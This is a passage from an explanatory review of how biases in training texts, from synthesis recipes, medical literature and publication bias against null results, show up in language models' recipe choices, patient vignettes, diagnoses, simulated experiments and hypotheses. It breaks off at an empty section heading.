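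Prein and colleagues also asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 24 times for conditions to make barium titanate, a common ceramic, and compared the variety of its answers with that of 24 published recipes. The model's temperatures and times clustered tightly around the average, while the published ones varied more and included some much longer baking times. This is amplification in the sense used here, because the output was more uniform than the literature. Combining answers from three models recovered more of the spread in the published recipes.

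Combining models may help less when the task is more open. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to propose new hypotheses extending 50 papers on AI for materials. By one measure, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from different models to 3.6. The researchers did not collect hypotheses from scientists, whose ideas for extending the same paper might also have been similar to one another.

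Neither test shows whether a model can be right when it departs from common practice. Testing that requires running the experiments, including ones that are likely to fail. For *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues ran such experiments at Altrove, a company in Paris. They tried to make each of eight oxides under the same 30 sets of baking conditions and measured the purity of each product. Nobody had published a recipe for three of the oxides, and the researchers kept the identities of those three secret, so no model could have learned the answers from the literature.

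They then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two recipes at a time for the same material and asked which would give the purer product. It was right 72% of the time. When two recipes differed in their highest temperature, it chose the hotter one in 72% of cases. Hiding the names of the material and its ingredients lowered its accuracy only to 68%, but hiding the temperatures lowered it to 56%. The model was therefore relying mostly on a general preference for hotter recipes, which was often correct because more heat gave a purer product for most of the eight materials.

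The most informative case was one of the unpublished materials, whose purity fell as the temperature rose. When the chemistry was hidden, the model was right in only 25% of comparisons, about what a simple bias toward higher temperatures would produce. When the material was identified, the model was right in 62%. It evidently applied chemistry to override its usual bias, and it could not have copied the answer from a published recipe.

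This is the best evidence so far that a language model can successfully depart from common practice when planning a synthesis, but it comes from one material. For another of the unpublished materials, the model did worse with knowledge of the chemistry (45%) than without it (57%). A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was right only 48% of the time on the material that needed less heat. The task also required only a choice between two given recipes, which is easier than proposing an unusual one.

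Overall, the model was right 78% of the time for materials with published recipes and 62% for those without, although with so few materials the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, missing training data may not fully explain it, because heat improved purity much more consistently among the published materials than among the new ones. Perhaps chemists are more likely to have already made the materials that respond to ordinary treatment, so a rule drawn from the literature would work less well on the rest. Van Tilborg and colleagues did not count how often published recipes favour high temperatures, so it is unclear where the model's preference came from.

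In a simulated search for the best recipe, the language model was most useful in the first round, when a standard statistical program had no data to work with. The program caught up by the second round. Showing the model its best and worst results so far improved its ranking of the remaining recipes for most of the materials. This made almost no difference for the material that needed less heat, where correcting the model's preference would have helped most.

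### Adding failed experiments

Published recipes seldom include results as poor as many of those from Altrove. The average yield in the Suzuki data was 77%, and a program that predicted 77% for every reaction was off by 16.3 points on average. The best of Beker and colleagues' networks was off by 15.6. Because the networks were trained on so few bad results, they also underestimated how much conditions matter. They predicted a difference of only 5 to 10 points between the best and worst conditions for a pair of molecules, when the real differences were about 20 to 30.

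High yields are common for other reactions too. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* found high yields in both papers and patents for a reaction that attaches nitrogen to a ring. It suggests chemists may have improved low-yielding reactions before publishing them. If so, the reported yields are accurate, but the attempts that led to them are missing.

Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues tested how much such omissions matter by deliberately degrading datasets for four common organic reactions. According to the magazine ChemistryViews, they added experimental error, narrowed the range of experiments or removed the negative results. Adding error harmed yield predictions least, while removing negative results had a fundamental effect. This is good evidence that failed experiments are useful training data, because the researchers could compare programs trained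 with and without them.

Training on real failures can also help in practice. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a program trained on unpublished failures chose conditions for making new vanadium selenites, and its choices succeeded more often than those of experienced chemists. But records of real failures are scarce, so some researchers generate artificial failures. *FREA* (2026) describes a test of whether programs can tell workable reactions from unworkable ones. The researchers started with a model that predicts reaction products and trained it further on 800,000 recorded reactions, each paired with a generated one that the model learned to rank lower.

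The score measures how reliably a model rates workable reactions above unworkable ones, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It rose from 72.8 to 75.2 after training with the generated failures. A control model given the same extra training on only the recorded reactions fell to 71.4, so more successes alone did not help. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the gain is small. Generated failures also depend on someone's idea of what should fail, so a model trained on them could learn to reject an unusual reaction that would have worked.

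Companies have a better source in their electronic notebooks, which record failures as well as successes. In *Discovering synthesis targets* (Anker, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024), a debate among chemists and materials scientists, Marwin Segler said that public patent data were probably the best available for comparing programs in public. For programs meant for chemists to use, Segler recommended training on better curated in-house data, including notebooks. Notebooks still omit anything the chemist did not write down, which may include the humidity.

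## Diseases and population groups in medical text

A medical paper may leave out the patient's race or sex, much as a chemist's notebook may leave out the humidity. The effect on a model should be easier to check in medicine, because health surveys measure how common diseases are in different groups. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) checked this for the United States in *Cross-Care*. They ranked population groups by how common a disease is in each, by how often texts mention the group near the disease, and by how strongly language models associate the two.

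### Three rankings of the same groups

Chen and colleagues took their texts from the Pile, the public corpus used to train GPT-J. Two physicians drew up keywords for 89 diseases, six racial and ethnic groups and three genders. A program then counted co-occurrences, meaning places where a disease keyword and a group keyword appeared within 250 tokens of each other.

The researchers tested Pythia and Mamba, two model families trained only on the Pile. Each model scored sentences such as "Asthma patients are usually Black in America" in ten wordings, and the researchers ranked the groups for each model by average score. Their real-world data came from the US National Health Interview Survey, which had usable figures for only 15 of the 89 diseases.

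Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of groups and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If there are n groups, and the rankings agree on C pairs and disagree on D, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The divisor is the number of pairs. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 on average when they are unrelated. The figures for hypertension are below, along with the ranking from Meta's Llama 3, whose training data was not limited to the Pile.

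| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions in the Pile | 78,453 (1st) | 45,184 (2nd) | 12,759 (4th) | 15,834 (3rd) | 4,901 (5th) |
| Cases per 10,000 people | 2,390 (3rd) | 3,220 (1st) | 2,370 (4th) | 2,190 (5th) | 2,720 (2nd) |
| Llama 3 | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 1st | 4th |

Five groups make ten pairs. The Pile and the survey order five pairs the same way and five the opposite way, so τ = (5 − 5)/10 = 0. Llama 3 orders seven pairs the same way as the Pile, which gives τ = 0.4, and four the same way as the survey, which gives τ = −0.2. Its ranking for hypertension is therefore closer to the Pile's than to the survey's, as we would expect if it had inherited the bias of the texts. A single disease is weak evidence, though, because swapping two neighbouring groups changes τ by 0.2.

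### Mentions, patients and rates

This comparison is flawed because the Pile's figures are counts, while the survey's are rates per person. The two would differ even if the texts mentioned every patient exactly once. White Americans are the largest group, so they would then have the most mentions even for many diseases that are more common in other groups.

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), a similar study of another corpus, gives each group's share of the US population. Multiplying the survey's hypertension rates by these shares ranks the groups by number of patients, from most to fewest: White, Hispanic, Black, Asian, Indigenous. The Pile's agreement with this ranking is 0.6, compared with 0 for the ranking by rate.

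The same correction changes the comparison for Indigenous people, who appear severely neglected without it because they have the highest rate for 10 of the 15 diseases and the fewest mentions for 14. For diabetes, the survey implies about 31 times as many White patients as Indigenous ones, but the Pile has only about 10 times as many mentions. Per patient, the Pile therefore mentions Indigenous people with diabetes about three times as often as White people. The survey almost certainly lacks data on chronic kidney disease among Indigenous people, since Chen and colleagues list its rate as zero.

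The sentences that the models scored also concern numbers of patients rather than rates. If American hypertension patients are "usually" from any one group, that group is White, although Black Americans have the highest rate. A model could therefore rank the groups correctly for such a sentence and still score poorly against prevalence. This does not explain Llama 3's ranking for hypertension, which has a tau of 0 with the number of patients.

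### What the models' rankings followed

For Pythia and Mamba, agreement with the survey was near zero at every model size. Agreement with the Pile was usually higher, especially for gender, which is some evidence of inheritance. But the larger models generally matched the Pile's gender pattern less closely than the smaller ones did. For race, the group ranked first often differed between the models and the Pile, and the models did not match the Pile more closely for the diseases that appear in it most often. These results are weaker than the claim in Chen and colleagues' introduction that the models' associations align with the corpus whatever the model's size.

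Among models with other training data, the average tau with the survey ranged from −0.73 to 0.33, with a median of −0.05. Many of these models ranked the groups nearly the same way for every disease. For all 15 diseases, Llama 3 put Asian people first, Hispanic people last, and women ahead of men. Such a ranking probably reflects how readily the model uses the word for each group in that kind of sentence and has little to do with medicine.

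The gender scores show the same pattern. With only two groups, tau for a single disease is either 1 or −1. In Chen and colleagues' ranking, men have the higher rate for eight of the diseases and women for seven, so a model that always put men first would average (8 − 7)/15, or about 0.07, and one that always put women first would average about −0.07. Many of the models they tested in several languages scored exactly 0.07 or −0.07.

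Post-training changed the rankings without making them more accurate. The table shows how versions of one model, Mistral 7B, ranked racial groups in English.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Diseases with Black first | Diseases with White first | Tau with the original | Tau with the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | 38 | – | −0.11 |
| Developer's own instruction version | 62 | 27 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
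| Trained on example conversations | 2 | 87 | 0.40 | −0.23 |
| Trained on preferred answers | 6 | 83 | 0.40 | −0.23 |
| Continued pretraining on biomedical text | 74 | 15 | 0.37 | −0.04 |

After training on example conversations, the model almost never ranked Black people first, although the training had added no new facts about who gets these diseases. The rankings also varied by language. The original Mistral ranked White people first for 88 of the 89 diseases in Chinese and for all 89 in French. All the sentences were about patients in America, so a model relying on knowledge of prevalence should have given much the same rankings in each language.

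Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could have asked the models for prevalence figures directly. Their test measures associations, and a model with odd associations may still give the right figures when asked.

### The group that writers leave unnamed

Hansen and colleagues searched RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens modeled on the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model. They found mentions of 18 diseases and counted the race and gender terms within 50 words of each mention. Gender terms appeared near 43% of disease mentions, but race terms near only 8.23%. The table compares each group's share of the race terms with its share of the population.

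| Group | Share of race terms near diseases | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Native American | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Pacific Islander | 0.9% | 0.2% |

One reason for caution is that "black" and "white" are also colours, so a keyword search can count "white blood cells" as a mention of White people and "black stools" as a mention of Black people. Chen and colleagues tried software that uses context to determine the meaning, but it was too slow to run on the whole Pile.

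The two studies found different groups to be mentioned most often. White people were mentioned most for 87 of 89 diseases in the Pile, while Black terms outnumbered White ones in RedPajama. Three researchers worked on both studies, and both corpora are broad collections of English text, so the choice of keywords and diseases may account for much of the difference. Neither count is a reliable measure of how often people write about race until someone checks a sample of the matches by hand, as Kamath and colleagues did for captions.

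Even a perfect count of racial mentions would not give the racial makeup of the patients, because writers may treat White as the default and mention race mainly when a patient belongs to another group. Suppose a hospital has 80 White patients and 20 Black ones, and its doctors state the race of one in ten White patients and half the Black ones. They will record eight patients as White and ten as Black, so Black patients will make up 56% of those whose race is stated but only 20% of all patients.

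A model told to include a patient's race may imitate the texts that state race, in which Black patients are over-represented, rather than the far larger number that omit it. The model would then inherit a reporting bias, though nobody has tested whether this happens.

### Patients that models invent

Much of the evidence about models comes from asking them to write vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary patients like those used to teach medical students. In 2023, Zack, Lehman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 vignettes for each of 18 diseases for *Coding Inequity*. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 49 of the 50 patients were Black women. All the patients with rheumatoid arthritis or multiple sclerosis were women. Women and people of African ancestry do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but many patients are neither female nor of African ancestry.

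Hansen and colleagues compared these vignettes with their own counts. The texts over-represented Black people for nearly every disease, and GPT-4's vignettes usually exaggerated this, especially for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis. For tuberculosis, the texts under-represented Hispanic patients relative to actual cases, while GPT-4 over-represented them.

The tuberculosis result is hard to explain if GPT-4 simply copied word counts. Hansen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned strong associations from a small part of the text, or connected race to the disease through something else, such as poverty. OpenAI has also never released GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is only a stand-in.

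A model can exaggerate a true difference if it favours the most likely answer. But the temperature of 0.7 that Zack and colleagues used would have had only a small effect. About 64% of American sarcoidosis patients are women, and a model that had learned this proportion exactly would write about women 69% of the time at that temperature. Most of the skew must already have been in the model's probabilities.

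The gender bias in heart disease cases is even harder to explain this way. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o for 15,000 cases each. In GPT-4's cases, 90% of heart failure patients were men. About half of real patients are men, so there was no true majority to exaggerate. GPT-4 also made 88% of its hypertension patients men, compared with 49% in reality. In Chen and colleagues' counts from the Pile, men account for 50% of the gender mentions near hypertension. If GPT-4's training data were similar, simple co-occurrence cannot explain the result. GPT-4o was somewhat better overall, but 93% of its heart attack patients were men, compared with about 61% of real patients.

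Reasoning before answering has not solved the problem. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the vignette test with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For the median disease, o3-mini over-represented Black patients by 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4. In a sample of 20 vignettes, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning justified the choice of patient with phrases like "more prevalent in" but never cited a figure. Docking and colleagues suggest that reasoning may strengthen stereotypes by making them explicit. Their prompts specified American patients, so the skew is not simply a result of the models using another country's demographics.

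Other kinds of simulation have similar problems. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared 28,800 simulated mental health responses from four models with US survey data. The simulated patients looked convincing individually, but as a group they did not match any real population.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, found the same skew in OLMo-7B and looked for its source inside the network. In the sarcoidosis vignettes the model generated, 98% of the patients were women. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the word "Male" in "The patient is Male". They then inserted this activity, at double strength or more, into one middle layer as the model processed the name of a disease. Every vignette then described a male patient, and in the published example, the patient's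 medical history barely changed.

This shows that the model infers a gender from the name of the disease, before it writes anything about the patient. Activity recorded from the word "prostate" had the same effect and even changed "she" to "he" in sentences about nurses and secretaries. Race was harder to alter because the model encodes it across more layers.

### From invented patients to diagnoses

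Zack and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's stereotyping extends from writing vignettes to diagnosing patients. They gave it 19 teaching cases, changing only the patient's race or gender. In seven of them, the change significantly affected where GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. One case was a sexually active student with a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for every White patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the remaining men, it ranked gonorrhoea first.

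GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging for 34% of Black patients and 43% of White patients. It also rated a cardiac stress test as highly important for 57.5% of women and 70.5% of men with the same symptoms. But GPT-4's biases did not simply reproduce those of doctors. The cardiologists who originally judged the stress-test case showed no significant gender difference in their assessments of the test. In another case, GPT-4 was more likely to rate White patients and men as exaggerating their pain, although doctors are usually criticized for taking pain less seriously in women and minorities.

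Krieger and colleagues compared GPT-4o's suggested diagnoses for 50 real hospital notes with the diagnoses at discharge. Swapping the patient's gender significantly changed the rank of the correct diagnosis in 11 notes, ranking it lower for women in eight and for men in three. The largest gap was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the main artery, which had an average rank of 6.2 for men and 9.1 for women. In eight of the 11 notes, the gap was less than one place. In four, GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic higher for women.

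Studies of this kind need to measure how often a model changes its answer when nothing about the patient changes. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on fifty cases in which the patient's sex should not have mattered. The lists of likely diagnoses for men and women differed by at least one item in 58 to 78% of cases. But the researchers do not report comparing repeated runs for the same sex, and the lists differed more at higher temperature settings, so some of the difference was probably random.

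Their other results are harder to attribute to chance. When they withheld the patient's sex and made the models guess it, all four labelled every psychiatry and rheumatology patient female and every cardiology patient male. When allowed to abstain, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini always did, and the other three did in 58 to 84% of cases. The models had the stereotypes but often did not apply them unless they had to choose.

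Tests of newer models have found much smaller effects on decisions. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases. They based their conclusion that the models were biased on 10 statistically significant results from 216 comparisons between racial groups, but chance alone would produce about 11 at the usual 5% threshold. Working from text, GPT-5 was right 80.5 to 82.3% of the time for every combination of race, sex and prompt. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a study of dental X-rays, found consistent but tiny effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women a better prognosis by 0.043 points on a five-point scale, and GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex.

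The most careful test concerns pain, where human bias is well documented. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models in 24 configurations the same cases with patients of four races and two sexes. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name. They compared each patient with a White man who had the same symptoms, using the same random seed, and repeated prompts to measure how much the models' answers varied. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. All the differences in rated pain were reliably smaller than one point on a ten-point scale.

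The results for opioids are less certain because the first of the two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient. Depending on that choice, the same White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Earlier researchers had found significant differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3 on some of the same cases. Those models had no instruction-following post-training, which may partly explain why the results differ, but the newer models differ from them in many other ways.

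*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model can give every patient the same answer but include assumptions about a group's lifestyle or pain tolerance in its explanation. A doctor who reads these assumptions could still treat the patient differently.

### Medical corpora and medical adaptation

Researchers can isolate the effect of the texts by training the same model on different corpora. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, did this with three small architectures and three corpora of 89 billion tokens. One corpus, HC4, consisted mostly of medical and scientific papers, and the other two were general collections. The researchers then gave all nine models cases involving pain and measured how the probability of each drug changed when they added the patient's ethnicity, gender or age.

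The corpus did affect the results. Models trained on HC4 tended to raise the probability of painkillers for Black and Asian patients, while those trained on general text tended to lower it. For elderly patients, the medical models lowered the probability of opioids, and the general ones raised the probability of pain relief. But models with different architectures sometimes differed even when trained on the same corpus. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

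Here "over-prescribing" means giving a drug a higher probability when the patient's ethnicity is stated than when the same case omits it, which may or may not be better treatment. The score counts how many drugs shifted, not how far. Maslenkova and colleagues did not count how often their corpora link each group with each drug, so the experiment shows that the training texts affect the models' output but not that the models reproduced the texts' frequencies. American doctors have often undertreated Black patients' pain, yet the medical models tended to over-prescribe for them. Research papers may be a poor record of what doctors prescribe, and many that discuss race and pain criticise undertreatment.

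Developers more often adapt an existing model to medicine than train one from scratch. Chen and colleagues found that continued pretraining on medical text did not make Llama 2's rankings more accurate either, and that it barely improved Mistral's rankings in English.

*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026) found that three medically adapted models showed the same gender stereotypes as general models from the same families, but slightly more strongly. The researchers removed gender from 958 French patient records and asked each model to guess it from details such as occupation, smoking and marital status, on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male). Most models, and some of the nine students who tried the task, associated manual workers with men and homemakers with women.

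The increase is weak evidence that medical adaptation strengthens stereotypes. Two of the adapted models were based on Llama 3, but Ngo and colleagues compared them with the later Llama 3.3. In a smaller sample, one of the two associated occupations with gender more strongly than Llama 3.3 did, and the other less strongly. The score also counts any answer other than "uncertain" as biased, even a guess that would usually be right.

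### When a difference between groups is real

Some differences between groups are real, and doctors use them, as Zack and colleagues accept. Hansen and colleagues argue against removing all references to race and gender from training data, because models could then no longer learn associations that help with diagnosis. They add that matching the population exactly could make small groups such as Pacific Islanders disappear from a model's output.

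This is a good argument for letting models use group differences, but not for exaggerating them. If 64% of sarcoidosis patients are women, and there are equal numbers of men and women, a woman's risk is about 1.8 times a man's (64/36). In OLMo's vignettes, 98% of the patients were women. If that share were accurate, a woman's risk would be 49 times a man's, and a doctor who believed this would hardly consider the disease in men.

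Docking and colleagues suggest, however, that models may be writing typical cases when researchers expect a representative sample. A vignette is not an estimate of risk, and someone who asks for one typical patient may reasonably get a woman every time. But if a teacher uses the same prompt for a whole course, the students may never see a man with the disease. Docking and colleagues propose telling models to follow published statistics, or showing them the cases they have already written, but did not test either remedy.

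It is harder to say which differences count as bias in diagnosis. The same chest pain can point to different causes in a man and a woman, so a model that gave both the same list of likely causes could be wrong. Zack and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing cases where the patient's group should not matter, but they concede that experts might still have given different answers for different groups. A better test would compare the model's accuracy on large numbers of real patients from each group. Krieger and colleagues came closest by using real discharge diagnoses, but they had only 50 notes, all from one hospital, and they created half the patients in their comparison by swapping the gender in those notes.

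A woman with a heart condition might wait longer for the right test because a model ranked anxiety too high, and developers could pass on stereotypes by training new models on invented patients. Zack and colleagues doubt that doctors would notice such biases, because each doctor sees one case at a time. So far, researchers have measured only what models write about patients described on paper. Krieger and colleagues say that they did not measure delays and that the clinical importance of the differences they found is unknown.

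Any such harm also has to be compared with the care patients receive now. In one emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar. A model that treated women and men alike could make care fairer if doctors followed its advice, but none of these studies tested a model in a hospital.

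## Research papers: positive results and much-cited work

A model trained on papers from medicine, or almost any other science, learns mostly from studies that found an effect. When a study finds none, researchers may abandon it, editors may reject it, or the result may appear only in a footnote. This selection for positive results is called publication bias. A model that inherited it would predict effects more often than they occur, which researchers can check by comparing its predictions with the results of real experiments.

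### How rarely papers report finding nothing

Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, measured the bias toward positive results in political science. They used the language model GPT-5 mini to read 101,475 articles published in 156 journals since 2010, after a trial in which it missed fewer details than trained graduate students did. Of these articles, 39,820 used statistical tests. A null result is one that is not statistically significant, usually because chance alone would produce an effect at least as large more than 5% of the time. Among the 39,820 articles, 94% reported at least one significant result in the abstract, and only 1.7% had abstracts that reported null results alone.

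To estimate how many null results there should be, Briggs and colleagues assumed that 75% of the hypotheses political scientists test are true, that a test detects a true effect 25% of the time, and that 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out significant by chance. The expected share of null results is then

1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80

A study with five independent tests, each with a 20% chance of a significant result, would find nothing significant about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). To match the published abstracts, a study that finds nothing significant must have only about a 3.8% chance of appearing in print with a null result in its abstract. The calculation assumes that studies with a significant result always appear, so they are about 26 times as likely to appear. Across a range of assumptions, the researchers estimate that they are between 10 and 100 times as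 likely.

The bias is weaker when researchers register their plans before a study. Among articles on such preregistered studies, 6.3% of abstracts reported only null results. Briggs and colleagues also cite a comparison from psychology in which 96% of ordinary articles had significant results, but only 44% of registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, expresses the bias as the gap between the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful and the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan puts the first at 92% and the second at 36%, from a project that repeated 100 studies. The resulting gap of 56 percentage points is probably too high, since a repeated study can also miss a real effect. Chauhan also argues that an AI system that searches the literature, writes hypotheses and judges them could amplify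 the bias by a factor of 2.18. But that figure is the product of three rough guesses (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2), so it is not evidence about what models do.

### Simulated participants

One test is to have a model play the participants in an experiment whose result is already known. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, did this for 156 experiments from psychology and management journals, using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects. But where the original study had found no significant effect, they produced one in 68 to 83% of cases. On a standard scale, the models' effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones.

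We would expect this from models that had inherited publication bias, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The first is that simulated participants may be too alike. GPT-4's margin of error was narrower than the original study's for 97% of the effects. Suppose a treatment raises people's ratings by half a point in a study with 50 people per group. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the test statistic is 1.25, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance. If simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same half-point gives a statistic of 5. The simulation would then produce a highly significant result even though the treatment had no larger effect than it did in people.

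Post-training could cause this, since it made Olmo 3's answers much more alike. It may also be why the models reproduced experiments about race and ethics less often. Cui and colleagues attribute the lower rate to training that discourages biased answers.

The second explanation is that some of the original null results were wrong. On Briggs and colleagues' assumptions, 56% of tests miss a true effect (0.75 × 0.75) and 80% give a null result, so about 70% of null results miss a real effect. If psychology were similar, models could find an effect for 70% of null results and be right every time. Null results published in leading psychology journals probably come from stronger studies than average, so the share that miss a real effect should be lower. Until someone repeats those experiments with many more people, we can't tell how many of the models' extra effects are false.

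Most other simulations provide little evidence on this question. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) points out that almost all earlier tests checked only whether effects went in the right direction, which would not reveal an effect where there should be none. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 simulated 70 survey experiments on national samples. Its estimates of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, at least as well as human forecasters' estimates did. But the correlation would have been just as high if GPT-4 had doubled every effect.

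Post-training may also make simulations better. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments about business decisions. It identifies training on instructions as a key factor in reproducing the results, because such training incorporates human judgements and preferences.

### Forecasts of new experiments

A model can also forecast an experiment's result from its plan. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) collected plans that economists had registered in advance and compared models' forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The main sample had 1,459 forecasts for 36 papers, nearly all about randomised experiments.

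The models' forecasts were much more accurate than always predicting zero, which might not have been true if the models greatly exaggerated effects. For the 21 most recent papers, GPT-6 Astra had an average squared error of 0.021 (in squared standard deviations of the outcome), compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The lines relating results to forecasts had slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 for three recent models, where 1 would be ideal. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of the ranges did.

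These forecasts are a strong counterexample to the idea that models trained on published papers must predict large effects everywhere. But Vivalt could only use experiments whose results had become public. Although registration makes it harder for authors to choose among results within a paper, they can still decide not to write one. If economists tend not to write up experiments that found nothing, a model with the same bias as the literature would still look accurate.

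The contrast with the simulated participants suggests that the task matters. Cui and colleagues' models answered as individual people, and the effect was calculated by comparing their answers. Vivalt's models gave a number and a range of uncertainty, so uniform answers could not inflate the result. Vivalt's models were also much newer, and nobody has run both methods with the same model on the same experiments.

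*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) appears to have found the opposite of exaggeration. Five models predicted how much each of 269 ideas would change the score of a machine-learning program. Half the ideas were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. The paper concluded that every model underestimated large changes, because a line fitted to the predicted changes plotted against the real ones had a slope below 1 (0.61 for Opus 5.5).

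But that line would be too flat for any sensible forecaster with incomplete information, who should predict moderate changes when unsure. A better check for exaggeration is to plot the average real change against the change a model predicted. The slope of this second line is the share of variance explained divided by the first slope, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80. On average, real changes were therefore about 20% smaller than Opus 5.5 predicted, and about 32% smaller than GPT-6 Astra predicted. The models exaggerated losses as well as gains, so this doesn't look like a bias towards success. They were also no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas.

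*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes a more direct test in medicine, which would give models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from a public register and ask how likely each was to succeed. A register includes trials that never led to a paper, so this could avoid the blind spot in Vivalt's data if those trials' outcomes can be found. The paper predicts that models will give failed trials too high a chance of success. But even an unbiased forecaster would give some failed trials good odds, so it would be fairer to compare the average forecast with the overall success rate.

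### Who proposes that nothing will happen

Scientists sometimes hypothesize that an expected effect is absent, for example that speaking two languages makes no difference to mental performance once income is taken into account. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, measured how often models do the same. They gave 26 models the background and central puzzle from papers, without the authors' hypotheses, and had each model propose as many hypotheses as the authors had. One test used 10,000 journal articles from 2026 that the models were very unlikely to have seen. In about 1.0% of these articles, the authors had hypothesized that there would be no effect, while no model did so for more than 0.35%.

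The models amplified the bias in the literature, proposing hypotheses that were more one-sided than the literature's own. In the main study, which used preprints, none of the models proposed a null hypothesis in 90.6% of the cases where the authors had. A preference for the most likely answer could cause this, since a null hypothesis is probably rarely the most likely one.

Part of the difference might come from the prompt. A puzzle about how a hormone influences a disease already implies that it does. Bao and colleagues gave the models the paper's whole introduction, with the hypotheses removed, but this made no consistent difference. Models that could search the web also rarely proposed a null. But many of the papers' authors would have had early results suggesting that the effect was absent, an advantage that no prompt could supply.

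To see whether post-training was responsible, the researchers compared three models with their pretrained versions. Post-training reduced the number of null hypotheses by 71% in Qwen3-4B and by 91% in Ministral-3B, but increased it by 3% in OLMo-3-7B. Post-training evidently can reduce null hypotheses, but it doesn't always, and all three models are small. The training texts remain a plausible cause, but nobody has tested this by retraining a model on texts with more null results.

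Vivalt's results suggest that a model may forecast a tiny effect when asked for a number, even if it seldom proposes a null hypothesis unprompted.

Models also rarely rejected ideas. When Bao and colleagues had models rate hypotheses, nearly all the scores fell in the upper middle of the scale, whereas scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 on a nine-point scale. The lack of low scores could come from post-training that rewards agreeable answers, but Bao and colleagues did not compare the ratings with those of models before post-training.

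Such habits could eventually change the literature. Bao and colleagues examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science and found that the share of abstracts without a null statement had been falling, then rose after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Researchers' use of AI may have contributed, but so may a shift towards topics with large datasets, where tests more often reach significance. Polishing by AI does not seem to be the cause, since null statements remained as common after Claude Opus 5.5 polished 100,000 abstracts from 2019 under instructions to keep the content.

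### When models discount weak evidence

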